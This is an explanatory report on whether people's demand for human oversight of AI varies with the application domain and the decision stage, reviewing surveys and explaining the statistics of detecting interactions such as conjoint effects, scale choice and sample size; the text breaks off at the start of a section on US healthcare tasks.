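# Whether human oversight demands differ across application domains and decision stages

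## What oversight demand, application domain and decision stage mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system's output and correct or stop the system when something goes wrong. People ask for more oversight in some situations than in others. An employer might use one system to rank CVs for a recruiter to read and another to reject applicants outright. A hospital might use one program to flag a suspect region on a head scan and another to stop a patient's treatment.

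CV sorters are already on the market. Tests in *Humanless Resources* (July 2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) that many employers who automate recruitment likely rely on decisions that significantly affect applicants and involve no meaningful human input. For the scan, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* a tool that highlights parts of a head CT and scores the probability of a bleed. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) presented the decision to stop treatment as a scenario to the Swiss public in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*.

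An application domain is a field in which someone uses AI, such as hiring or medicine. A decision stage is the point in a decision at which the AI acts. A hiring system that sorts applications or a medical system that flags problems leaves a person to decide what to do with the output, whereas a system that rejects or stops does not. People would plausibly want more human involvement in medicine than in hiring, and more in stopping than in flagging. It is less clear whether the effect of stage depends on the domain, so that moving from flagging to stopping raises the demand for human involvement more than moving from sorting to rejecting does. If it does, a sensible oversight rule has to specify the domain and the stage together.

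### Oversight demand

Oversight demand is how much human involvement or review a person says an AI-assisted decision should have. Human review means a person checks an AI output and has the power to change or reject it. Demand is a stated preference, and it is easy to confuse with four other things that researchers measure or lawmakers prescribe.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, a survey covering 100 tasks, adopted a standard definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They measured trust with statements about the AI's ability and its alignment with the respondent's values, and asked separately how much control the respondent wanted to keep. Trust correlated with willingness to hand over control more strongly than anything else they measured did.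 But someone can think a program is accurate and still want a judge to decide whether a prisoner goes free. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a study of 448 software developers at Microsoft, distinguish whether AI can do a piece of work, which is a question of trust, from whether it should.

Acceptance is closer to oversight demand, but survey results for the two differ. Baumann's team asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make a given decision, and then what the best way of making that decision would be. In the 2023 wave of the survey, averaged over seven scenarios, 52% of answers rated a decision by AI as rather unacceptable or not acceptable at all, but only about 26% reserved the decision for humans without any AI. Many who object to AI deciding must therefore want it to advise, or even to decide under supervision.

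A legal duty of oversight binds whoever builds or runs a system, regardless of what the affected person wants. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues organised, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that this duty covers only some forms of human involvement. Her wider list includes limiting AI to a supporting role and having a person re-examine an output after someone contests it, and a member of the public might well want either. She also notes that the duty does not apply to systems meant only for a "preparatory task", so the law already includes something like decision stage, though she leaves open how to read the exception.

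Demand for human review is also distinct from what review achieves, which only measurement can establish. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to a process does not in itself produce better outcomes. People can ask for a check that catches nothing, or reject one that would have caught a serious error. What respondents want is also distinct from what they think works. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults separate questions about how much of a task they wanted an AI to do and how much collaboration the task would need to succeed.

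The choice of respondents and the role they answer in also matter. Lubars and Tan ran two versions of their survey, asking respondents to imagine either doing the task themselves or asking someone else to do it. The Microsoft developers spoke about their own work. The Swiss respondents judged decisions about borrowers, patients and prisoners, most of whom they would never meet. A decision subject (the person the decision is about) may have a different view from all of these respondents. The EDPS observes that people do not always know that an automated system is deciding about them, so decision subjects sometimes have no occasion to form a view.

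### Four steps of human control

Surveys commonly measure oversight demand on a four-step scale. In Baumann and colleagues' wording, the AI can decide "independently and automatically"; the AI can decide, but a human should always check and intervene if necessary; a human should decide, with advice from the AI; or only a human should decide, without AI. Lubars and Tan used much the same steps six years earlier but numbered them in the opposite direction, with full automation at the top.

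The two middle steps have attracted a pair of labels. A human is *in the loop* when an output takes effect only after a person approves it, and *on the loop* when the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Lauber-Rönsberg uses the terms in this way, and so does the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which adds a human *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews performance in the aggregate. Usage elsewhere is less tidy. The same phrase stands for different steps in two of the surveys:

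| Step on the scale | Label in Baumann and colleagues | Label in Lubars and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | AI only | AI only |
| AI decides and a human checks | Human on the loop | Human in the loop |
| Human decides with AI advice | Human in the loop | Machine in the loop |
| Human only | Human only | Human only |

A headline that people want "a human in the loop" could mean that they want the AI to lead or to follow, so the descriptions of the steps are more reliable than the labels.

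Even the descriptions leave unclear whether a human who always checks an AI's decision does so before or after it takes effect. The timing matters little for a fake-news label on a social network, but it may be crucial for a treatment. Choudhuri and colleagues specify the timing in a five-level scale. At the third level, the AI may act, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off. At the fourth, the AI decides and acts unless the developer uses a veto. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) uses a different five-level scale, which runs from no human involvement to a system that cannot function without continuous human involvement. Results from one scale do not convert neatly to the other.

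AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, make the scheme even harder to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving every action an agent takes in a long task as inherently impossible. A person can still approve selected steps, such as a payment, but someone has to choose which ones.

### Decision stage

The idea of stages comes from engineering research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions of a system, to give designers an objective basis for deciding which to automate and how far. Information acquisition is gathering data. Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data, including predictions. Decision selection is choosing one of several options, and action implementation is carrying it out. Designers can automate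 each function to a different level, so a system may gather data with almost no human help but have no part in the decision.

A loan application passes through all four stages. First, a person or program collects the applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit record. At a low level of automation, a loan officer requests each document and the software files it; at a high level, the software fetches the records and filters what the officer sees. In the analysis stage, a simple program calculates the ratio of debt to income, while a more advanced one reduces the whole file to a single probability of default. The lender then decides whether to approve the loan, refuse it or perhaps offer a smaller sum. Software can list those options, recommend one or choose one itself. Finally, the money is released or the refusal is sent, and the software may wait for the officer to confirm this step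 or carry it out automatically.

Earlier automation still influences the decision when a person is responsible for decision selection. The EDPS notes that a recommendation reflects a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The tool's formal role was information analysis, and officers decided about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. A system can therefore influence a different stage from the one at which it formally acts, and survey respondents may have either stage in mind.

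Combining stages with the four-step scale is also complicated because some answers on the scale imply a stage. A respondent who answers that a human should decide with AI advice is choosing a stage as well as a level of control, because the answer places the AI's contribution before the final choice. A study of stage therefore has to describe the AI's role in each case before asking how much human involvement the case should have. If the answer options define that role instead, stage becomes part of the outcome and can't explain it.

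Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with an earlier critic that models like the four-stage one may not describe what operators actually do, and that their predictions fit poorly with real-life observation. Choudhuri's team used a single scale instead of the four stages because it was easier to compare across very different software tasks. Lubars and Tan observe that the model mainly concerns performance (capability, reliability and cost), whereas they were interested in what people prefer. The stages still work well enough as a vocabulary for saying where in a decision the AI acts, but these points are good reasons not to treat them as a theory of how reviewers behave or what the public wants.

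"Stage" has other meanings in this literature. In recruitment, it often means a step in the employer's process, such as screening, interview or final choice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes AI tools used throughout this process, from CV filtering and suitability scoring to online assessments and behavioural analysis. Each step can contain all four functions. During screening alone, software may collect the CVs, score them, choose a shortlist and send the rejections, so "AI at the screening stage" does not specify how much of the decision the AI makes. Other studies vary when advice arrives, for instance whether a radiologist sees the program's mark before or after reading the scan unaided. The AI does information analysis in both cases. The EDPS uses "stage" for a phase of a system's life cycle, with oversight possible before deployment as well as in operation. From here on, "decision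 stage" means one of the four functions, and this report uses separate terms for the other meanings.

### Application domain

Domain is in some ways the looser notion, although it looks simpler. "Medicine" or "lending" refers to several properties that tend to occur together, and people might be responding to any of them.

Application domains differ most obviously in their stakes. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research linking more consequential decisions to lower acceptance of AI. But Lubars and Tan, who expected perceived risk to correlate with a wish to keep control, found no significant correlation after correcting for multiple tests. Reversibility is a separate property, although high-stakes decisions are often hard to reverse. A borrower refused by one bank can try another, but a patient whose treatment stopped too soon may never make up the lost weeks.

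Subjectivity is how much a decision depends on judging a person without an agreed measure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 US experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating work. These are all workplace decisions, so subjectivity varied while the domain stayed the same.

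Domains also differ in their professional norms about who may decide and who answers for a mistake. Doctors work under far more of these norms than social network moderators do. This varies within a single field too, since the Microsoft developers were less willing to let AI act for them on tasks for which they felt accountable. Last, domains differ in how well the decision subject can check the result. A traveller can see at once that an assistant has booked the wrong flight, but a rejected job applicant sees neither the score nor the other CVs, and can do little to tell a fair rejection from a faulty one.

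Each domain combines several properties, so a survey that finds a gap between two domains does not show which property is responsible. The gap also depends on which tasks represent each domain. Wheeler and colleagues covered nine domains with five tasks each and randomly assigned each respondent one task per domain, which left fewer than 60 answers per task on average. They chose the tasks to cover common activities and did not vary stakes or subjectivity in a controlled way. Their figure for physical health is an average over five quite different tasks. Regulators do not always reason by sector. The EDPS (2026), for example, asks in a checklist that oversight suit the specific context and be proportionate to the risk.

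### What it would mean for domain and stage to interact

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people answer on the four-step scale, from 1 for AI only to 4 for human only, and give 2 to the CV sorter and 3 to automatic rejection. If they give 2.5 to the scan flagger and 3.5 to the system that stops treatment, medicine adds half a step at either stage, and the later stage adds one step in either field. The two differences add up. But if the flagger gets 2 and the system that stops treatment gets 4, the later stage adds two steps in medicine and only one in hiring. This is an interaction, because how much the stage matters depends on the domain.

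To reveal such a pattern, a study has to present the same cases at more than one stage in more than one domain and keep the rest of the description as similar as possible. Comparing domains is not enough if each appears at only one stage, and neither is comparing stages within medicine alone.

An interaction of this kind could arise because people respond to whether an action can be undone. Acting on a wrong output might be irreversible in medicine but correctable in hiring. If reversibility is the reason, the same pattern would appear within a single domain where some actions can be undone and others cannot. The interaction could also run in the opposite direction. Patients might want a doctor closely involved even when the AI only flags a scan, so their demand for oversight would rise little at the later stage. Stage would then matter more in hiring, even though demand was higher in medicine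 at both stages.

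## How dependence between domain and stage is measured

The smallest study that can detect an interaction covers two domains at two stages. Suppose a researcher asks respondents whether a person should review an AI's work in lending and in medicine. At the screening stage, the AI only scores cases for a person to decide (information analysis). At the later stage, it makes the final decision (decision selection). In this invented example, 40% of respondents want human review of AI screening in lending, and 60% want it for the final decision. In medicine, the figures are 80% and 92%.

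### A difference between two differences

Researchers usually fit a model of this form to such data:

Y = a + b·Domain + c·Stage + d·(Domain × Stage) + error

Y is one respondent's answer, coded 1 for wanting review and 0 for not wanting it, so the average of Y is the share of respondents who want review. Domain is 0 for lending and 1 for medicine. Stage is 0 for screening and 1 for the final decision. The error term is the difference between one respondent's answer and the average for that combination of domain and stage.

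Putting in the zeros and ones gives the four averages. The lending average is a at screening and a + c at the final decision, a difference of c. The medicine average is a + b at screening and a + b + c + d at the final decision, a difference of c + d. Subtracting the lending difference from the medicine difference leaves d. In the example, the average rises from screening to the final decision by 12 points in medicine and 20 in lending, so d is 12 − 20 = −8 points.

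Imai (2015), in *Causal Interaction*, gives a second interpretation of the same quantity. Going from lending at screening to medicine at the final decision raises demand by 52 points. Changing only the domain from that starting point adds 40 points and changing only the stage adds 20, so the joint change is 8 points less than the sum. The gap between domains shrinks by these 8 points from screening to the final decision (40 to 32), and the gap between stages shrinks by the same amount from lending to medicine (20 to 12). The data therefore cannot show whether domain modifies the effect of stage or stage modifies the effect of domain.

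With this coding, b and c each measure the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. The coefficient c is 20, which is the effect of stage in lending alone. The main effect of stage is 16, the average of its effects in the two domains (20 and 12). Coding each factor as −0.5 and +0.5 makes b and c main effects and does not change d. Readers therefore need to know which coding the researchers used to interpret a published coefficient for stage.

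### Vignettes, conjoint experiments and repeated ratings

In a factorial vignette experiment, researchers write short cases, vary chosen details at random and ask people to judge them. Because of the randomization, people who read about a final decision in medicine do not differ systematically from those who read about screening in lending. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used this method in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, with 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three vignettes in random order, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it, with either its benefits alone or its benefits and one of three risks. A study of decision stage would keep this structure and vary what the AI does.

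A conjoint experiment varies more details at once. Respondents typically see two profiles side by side in a table and choose one, or rate both. If each profile describes a use of AI and respondents are asked how much human review it should have, d means the same as above. But human review is often one of the attributes, and respondents choose between systems with and without it. Demand for review is then already an effect, measured by how much including a reviewer raises a system's chance of being chosen. The influence of stage on that demand is therefore a two-way interaction, and the dependence of that influence on domain is a three-way interaction, which is harder still to estimate.

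Domain is also hard to vary within a paired choice because few respondents could sensibly choose between a loan program and a scan reader. Both profiles in a pair would normally share a domain, which makes domain a context variable. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating such variables as independently randomised attributes. When respondents must pick one of two systems from the same domain, the average chance of being chosen is 50% in every domain. Their choices therefore can't show which domain has the higher demand for oversight, but they can show whether stage affects choices more in one domain than in another.

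Both designs usually collect several answers from each person, and those answers are related. Someone who distrusts AI may want review in every case, so eight answers from each of 500 people carry less information about the public than 4,000 answers from different people. A multilevel model allows for this by adding terms for respondent i and scenario j:

Y = a + uᵢ + wⱼ + b·Domain + (c + sᵢ + tⱼ)·Stage + d·(Domain × Stage) + error

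The random intercept uᵢ is how much more or less review respondent i wants in general, and wⱼ is how much more or less review respondents want in scenario j. The random slope sᵢ lets the effect of stage vary between respondents, and tⱼ lets it vary between scenarios. With enough answers per respondent, the model can also let domain effects and domain-by-stage interactions vary between respondents. Leaving out a random slope when the effect varies usually makes the estimate of that effect look more precise than it is.

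Wuttke and colleagues used a model with a random intercept for each respondent and let the starting level differ between the three policy fields. Conjoint researchers more often fit an ordinary regression and correct the standard errors because each respondent gives several answers. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.) With repeated ratings, researchers can compare a person's own answers, which cancels out that person's general wariness. But someone who sees the same case at both stages may guess the purpose of the study and answer accordingly.

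### Average effects and their reference levels

Conjoint results usually appear as average marginal component effects, or AMCEs, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that a respondent chooses a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another level. The average runs over the distribution of all the other attributes. In symbols,

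AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = E[Ȳ(ℓ, A) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A)]

Here ℓ is the new level, ℓ₀ the reference level, A the set of other attributes, and Ȳ the average response to a profile with those features. The same averaging works for ratings and yes-or-no answers.

The average effect of stage depends on the mix of cases in the study. In the example, it is 16 points if half the cases are medical and 14 if three quarters are, even though respondents' views are the same. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) treats main effects in general as weighted averages whose weights the researcher chooses. An average can also hide an interaction entirely. If stage raised demand by 15 points in one domain and lowered it by 15 in another, its AMCE in an evenly split study would be zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a narrow confidence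 interval around zero shows a weak average effect, but the attribute may still have a strong total influence.

Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, reanalysed a conjoint experiment on voting in Uganda. Earlier studies had found that many voters favoured candidates of their own ethnic group unconditionally, but the original experiment found that voters tended to do so only when the candidate had a good record in office.

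A marginal mean is the average response to all profiles that have a given level. It is simpler than an AMCE because it needs no reference level. In the evenly split example, the marginal means are 60% for screening and 76% for the final decision. The AMCE is the difference, 16 percentage points. Readers can calculate any comparison if a study reports the mean for every combination of domain and stage.

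The choice of reference level causes more trouble with interactions. Suppose the example also has a middle stage, at which the AI recommends an option, and demand at that stage is 50% in lending and 90% in medicine. With screening as the reference, moving to a recommendation adds 10 points in both domains, so the interaction for recommendations is zero. With the final decision as the reference, moving back to a recommendation lowers demand by 10 points in lending and by 2 in medicine, so the interaction is +8. Both calculations use the same answers, but whether a reader concludes that recommendations play a part in the interaction may depend on which regression table they see.

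Egami and Imai showed that this holds in general, because the relative size of conventional interaction effects depends on the baseline. They proposed a measure that compares each combination with the prediction from the average effects of its parts. By this measure, the medical final decision in the three-stage example is about 2.7 points below its prediction, and the other two medical cases are each about 1.3 points above theirs. The differences between these figures stay the same whichever baseline the researcher picks. Egami and Imai also showed that the interactions under one measure are all zero only if those under the other are too. A joint F-test of all the interaction terms is therefore a valid test of whether any interaction exists.

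### How the scale can reverse the result

The rise in demand can be expressed in log-odds as well as percentage points. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which uses log-odds. The odds are the share who want review divided by the share who do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25 in lending, from 0.67 to 1.5, and by a factor of about 2.9 in medicine, from 4 to 11.5.

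| Domain | Screening | Final decision | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 40% | 60% | +20 | +0.81 |
| Medicine | 80% | 92% | +12 | +1.06 |
| Medicine minus lending | | | −8 | +0.25 |

Whether stage matters more in lending or in medicine depends on which of two correct calculations is used. As a share of all respondents, the increase in people wanting review at the final decision is larger in lending, at 20 of every 100 compared with 12 in medicine. As a share of the people who did not already want review, the increase is larger in medicine, at 60% compared with a third in lending.

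Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for psychologists who use response probabilities to study something they can't observe directly, such as memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100 km car journey. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for a car travelling at 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes for one travelling at 60 km/h.

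The right scale depends on the purpose. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a mentoring scheme to reduce quitting among employees. The scheme cut the chance of quitting by 13.9 percentage points among on-site staff and 3.4 among remote staff, but in log-odds its effect was larger for remote staff. Percentage points are the better measure for a company that wants to keep as many people as possible now. Log-odds may be better if the company cares about underlying dissatisfaction and expects the high on-site quitting rate to pass. Similarly, an agency estimating how many more people will ask for review needs percentage points, while a psychologist studying how strongly decision stage affects an underlying attitude may prefer log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan advise reporting results on several scales where more than one is defensible. The choice also affects findings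 from real data. In a conjoint experiment with US job seekers, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) found interactions that were distinguishable from zero in percentage points but not in log-odds.

Ceiling effects are the most visible form of the problem. If 90% of people already want review of medical screening, a later stage can add at most 10 points. A 20-point increase in lending would then produce a negative interaction, however strongly people felt about the medical decision. Avoiding extreme percentages helps, but Wagenmakers and colleagues show that changing the scale can create or remove an interaction even when no result is near a limit.

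A crossover interaction is safer because no order-preserving change of scale can remove it. Suppose that the later stage raised demand from 40% to 60% in lending but lowered it from 80% to 70% in medicine. Rescaling can change the distances between these four numbers, but 60 will remain above 40 and 70 below 80, so stage will still have opposite effects in the two domains. The crossing may be visible in only one of the two ways to plot the data. In this example, the medical line stays above the lending line when stage is on the horizontal axis, and the lines cross only when domain is on that axis, so researchers have to check both plots. Crossovers are also rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of a psychology journal, and only four were of this kind.

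The four-step scale of oversight demand also makes interaction hard to measure, because its steps are ordered but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose that between two decision stages, every respondent moves from step 2 to step 3 in hiring and from step 3 to step 4 in medicine. If the steps are numbered 1 to 4, demand rises by one in both domains, so there is no interaction. But the move from step 2 to step 3 passes the decision from the AI to a person, which could reasonably count as a double step. If the steps are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, the same answers show a rise of two in hiring and one in medicine, which is an interaction.

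On an ordinal rating scale, the numbers assigned to the steps can change which of two groups has the higher average. If half of one group chooses step 1 and half chooses step 4, its average is 2.5, below that of a group in which everyone chooses step 3. If the top step is numbered 10 instead of 4, the first group's average becomes 5.5, the higher of the two. A crossover in average ratings therefore needs more checking than a crossover in percentages.

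Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, recommend cumulative link models, which treat answers as ordered categories and estimate the thresholds between them. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted ten analyses that used such models and 71 that used analysis of variance, which assumes the categories are equally spaced. Cumulative link models avoid the arbitrary numbering, but their results still depend on scale because they measure the interaction in log-odds or on some other underlying scale.

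### How many respondents an interaction needs

Interactions take far more data than main effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the numbers for a balanced study with two levels of each factor. Let N people give one answer each, and let σ be the standard deviation of answers within each of the four groups. The main effect of stage compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is

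√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, and all four contribute uncertainty:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs four times the sample to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the standard error has to halve again, which brings the required sample to sixteen times the original.

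Gelman considers it a reasonable starting point to assume that an interaction is half the size of the main effect when effects vary moderately. For example, effects of 25 and 15 points in two groups average 20 and differ by 10. Effects of 30 and 10 also average 20 but differ by 20, so detecting the interaction takes four times the sample needed for the main effect. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no larger a sample to detect.

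The lending and medicine example fits the default exactly, with a main effect of stage of 16 points and an interaction of 8. About 220 respondents would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant main effect, allowing for the smaller spread of answers near 92%. (By convention, a result is significant if one at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero.) The same chance of detecting the interaction would require about 3,500 respondents. Detecting it as +0.25 in log-odds would require roughly 14,700, because log-odds are hard to estimate precisely for shares near 100%. The same data can therefore easily produce a significant interaction on one scale and an inconclusive one on the other. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* also shows that smaller interactions require much larger samples,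 with totals of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 as the interaction halves and halves again.

A study that is too small can miss interactions and exaggerate the ones it detects. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study are, on average, more than three times the true value. This is a good reason to distrust a large interaction found in a study of a few hundred people.

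Repeated ratings reduce the number of respondents needed, often considerably, because each person's general level of demand cancels out. The size of the reduction depends on how differently people react to domain and stage, which researchers can estimate in a pilot study.

### Testing for a difference and for the absence of one

Researchers who analyse each domain separately sometimes mistakenly infer that stage matters more in medicine than in lending because its effect is significant only in medicine. Suppose that stage adds 12 points in medicine and 8 in lending, each with a standard error of 5. The medical effect is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the lending effect is 1.6, which isn't. But the two effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the data are quite compatible with identical effects. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*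 (2011), an audit that *Confused interactions* (2019) discusses, documented this mistake in leading journals.

Conversely, stage can have a significant effect in both domains and still matter much more in one. The remedy in both cases is to test d itself in a model that contains both domains, as Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) did when they compared academic advising with medicine.

If d is not significant, the study has not shown that domain and stage work independently. With 800 respondents, an estimate of −8 points in the running example would have a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to +4. That interval includes zero, but also an interaction as large as the whole effect of stage in lending.

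An equivalence test checks directly for the absence of an interaction. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the largest interaction they would consider negligible, such as 5 points in either direction. They then test separately whether the true value is above −5 and whether it is below +5. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that any interaction is smaller than the bound. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Wang and colleagues set this bound in advance for their interactions.

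Choosing the bound requires judging how large an interaction would matter in practice. The bound applies to one scale only, so an interaction within 5 percentage points may still be sizeable in log-odds. Even if the true interaction were zero and answers varied only as much as in the example, a study with one answer per person would need nearly 10,000 respondents for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a 5-point bound.

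Studies of oversight usually measure several outcomes, which may include trust, fairness and acceptance as well as the demand for review. Each extra outcome increases the chance of a false positive. With eight independent outcomes and no real interaction in any of them, the probability of at least one significant interaction at the 5% level is about one in three. Researchers commonly correct for this with the Holm method or the Benjamini–Hochberg method. The Holm method limits the probability of any false positive. It compares the smallest of eight p-values with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.05/8, and declares the k smallest p-values significant.

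Kim and colleagues applied both the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections across eight outcomes. The two corrections can give different results. For example, if the three smallest of eight p-values are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018 and the rest are above 0.05, one result is significant under Holm and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Adding domains and stages also increases the number of tests. Six domains at four stages produce 15 interaction coefficients for a single outcome, and a joint test of all 15 should come before tests of individual coefficients.

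### Why one scenario cannot stand for a domain

Respondents judge particular cases, perhaps a mortgage application and a cancer treatment, but all these calculations treat their answers as measurements of lending and medicine in general. If each domain appears in only one scenario, the study cannot separate differences between the domains from differences between the two cases. A small overdraft and a blood-pressure prescription might give a different result. Adding respondents does not solve this, because it only makes the estimates for the mortgage and the cancer treatment more precise.

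The random slope tⱼ shows how much this can matter. Let τ be the standard deviation of the stage effect across scenarios in the same domain, and let the study use k scenarios per domain, each at both stages. With one answer per person, the squared standard error of d is then approximately

2τ²/k + 16σ²/N

Adding respondents shrinks only the second term. If τ is 6 points and each domain has one scenario, the standard error can't fall below about 8.5 points, which is more than the 8-point interaction in the example. Using ten scenarios per domain lowers that minimum to 2.7. Even with unlimited respondents, the study would need about nine scenarios per domain for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. A study with a single scenario per domain can't estimate τ, so its published standard error normally omits the first term.

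Wuttke and colleagues used one scenario each for tax, welfare and bail to avoid relying on a single context. They compare this design to topic sampling, in which researchers test an effect across a range of topics. The three scenarios support the claim that people's reactions are not peculiar to one of them, but a claim that people react differently to AI in bail than in tax would rest on one scenario for each. Wheeler and colleagues' survey has five tasks in each of nine domains, which gives a firmer basis for comparing domains. It would still provide limited evidence about an interaction between domain and stage if stage effects vary as much as in this calculation.

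How researchers pick scenarios matters as much as how many they use. If they choose life-threatening cases for medicine and routine ones for lending, using ten of each will only measure the effect of stakes more precisely. They could draw cases at random from a list of real uses to reach a conclusion about each domain as it exists. They could instead match cases on stakes and reversibility to test whether the domain matters beyond those two properties.

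## Surveys that compare application domains

Baumann and colleagues asked the Swiss public the same two questions about seven decisions before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, and weighted both samples to match the adult population. The answers are now more than three years old, so they show how demand for human oversight changed over that period but are a poor guide to its present level. They are still useful because few researchers have compared many fields with one questionnaire, as the team points out.

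### Seven decisions in Switzerland

Between the two waves, the share of answers that reserved a decision for humans rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, while no other answer gained support. Support for letting the AI decide while a human checks fell the most, from 30.0% to 26.1%. A human decision with AI advice remained the most popular choice (42.1%, then 40.6%), and few people wanted full automation in either wave (7.9%, then 6.7%). Baumann's team associates the change with the boom in generative AI, but two surveys 17 months apart cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in between.

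Responses varied much more between scenarios than between survey waves. About 40% of respondents found it entirely acceptable for AI to identify fake news on a social network, while only about 3% accepted AI ending a patient's therapy without human oversight. Acceptance was also very low for releasing prisoners and for hiring. In 2023, about 40% of people wanted only humans involved in the decisions the team classed as high-impact, which include ending therapy, releasing prisoners, hiring and medical diagnosis.

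These gaps, including the one between lending and medicine, narrowed in the year and a half between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the four-step scale, where 4 is human only, average demand for human oversight rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. The overall shares of answers imply that the average across all seven scenarios rose from about 2.72 to 2.86. The other five scenarios must therefore have risen by only about 0.1 on average, which shrank the gap between them and the two financial ones from roughly 0.4 to 0.2.

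A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios change domain and decision stage together. Sorted by the four functions of automation, they look like this:

| Scenario | What the AI would do | Decision stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Identify false stories on a social network | Information analysis |
| Medical diagnosis | Make a diagnosis from a patient's data | Information analysis |
| Insurance premium | Set a premium from past claims | Decision selection |
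| Loan | Decide whether a person gets a loan | Decision selection |
| Hiring | Choose a person for an interview from a CV | Decision selection |
| Ending therapy | Decide to stop a patient's treatment | Decision selection |
| Prisoner release | Decide whether to free an inmate | Decision selection |

Acceptance of AI for fake-news detection may be high because of the field, or because the AI only has to identify something and the scenario doesn't say what happens to the story afterwards. The hiring scenario covers only the choice of whom to interview, so a successful candidate still has to meet a person before getting the job, whereas the loan scenario ends with the loan granted or refused. Comparing hiring with lending in these data therefore also means comparing an intermediate choice with a final one. Whether diagnosis counts as identification or decision is debatable, because the acceptance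 question asked respondents to suppose that "this decision was made by an AI system", which makes a diagnosis sound like a decision.

Medicine is the only field that appears twice, and respondents accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for ending therapy. They also accepted it more readily for diagnosis than for hiring, so whether medicine ranks above or below hiring depends on which medical item is used. The difference between the two medical items might be an effect of stage, since diagnosis draws a conclusion and ending therapy acts on a patient's care. But ending therapy is also harder to undo, and it takes treatment away. Even if stage explained the whole difference, this would not show whether the effect of stage varies by field, because no other field appears at both stages.

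Unlike the other items, the two medical items both drew significantly more scepticism from women than from men, and that gap widened between the waves. French speakers' acceptance also fell significantly in the medical scenarios. Respondents thus seem to treat medicine as a meaningful category, even though their demand for oversight varies within it.

### Tasks within American healthcare

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a much newer survey, shows how widely demands for human oversight can vary within one field. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents could accept AI working on its own, accept it with a human doing the final review, or reject it.

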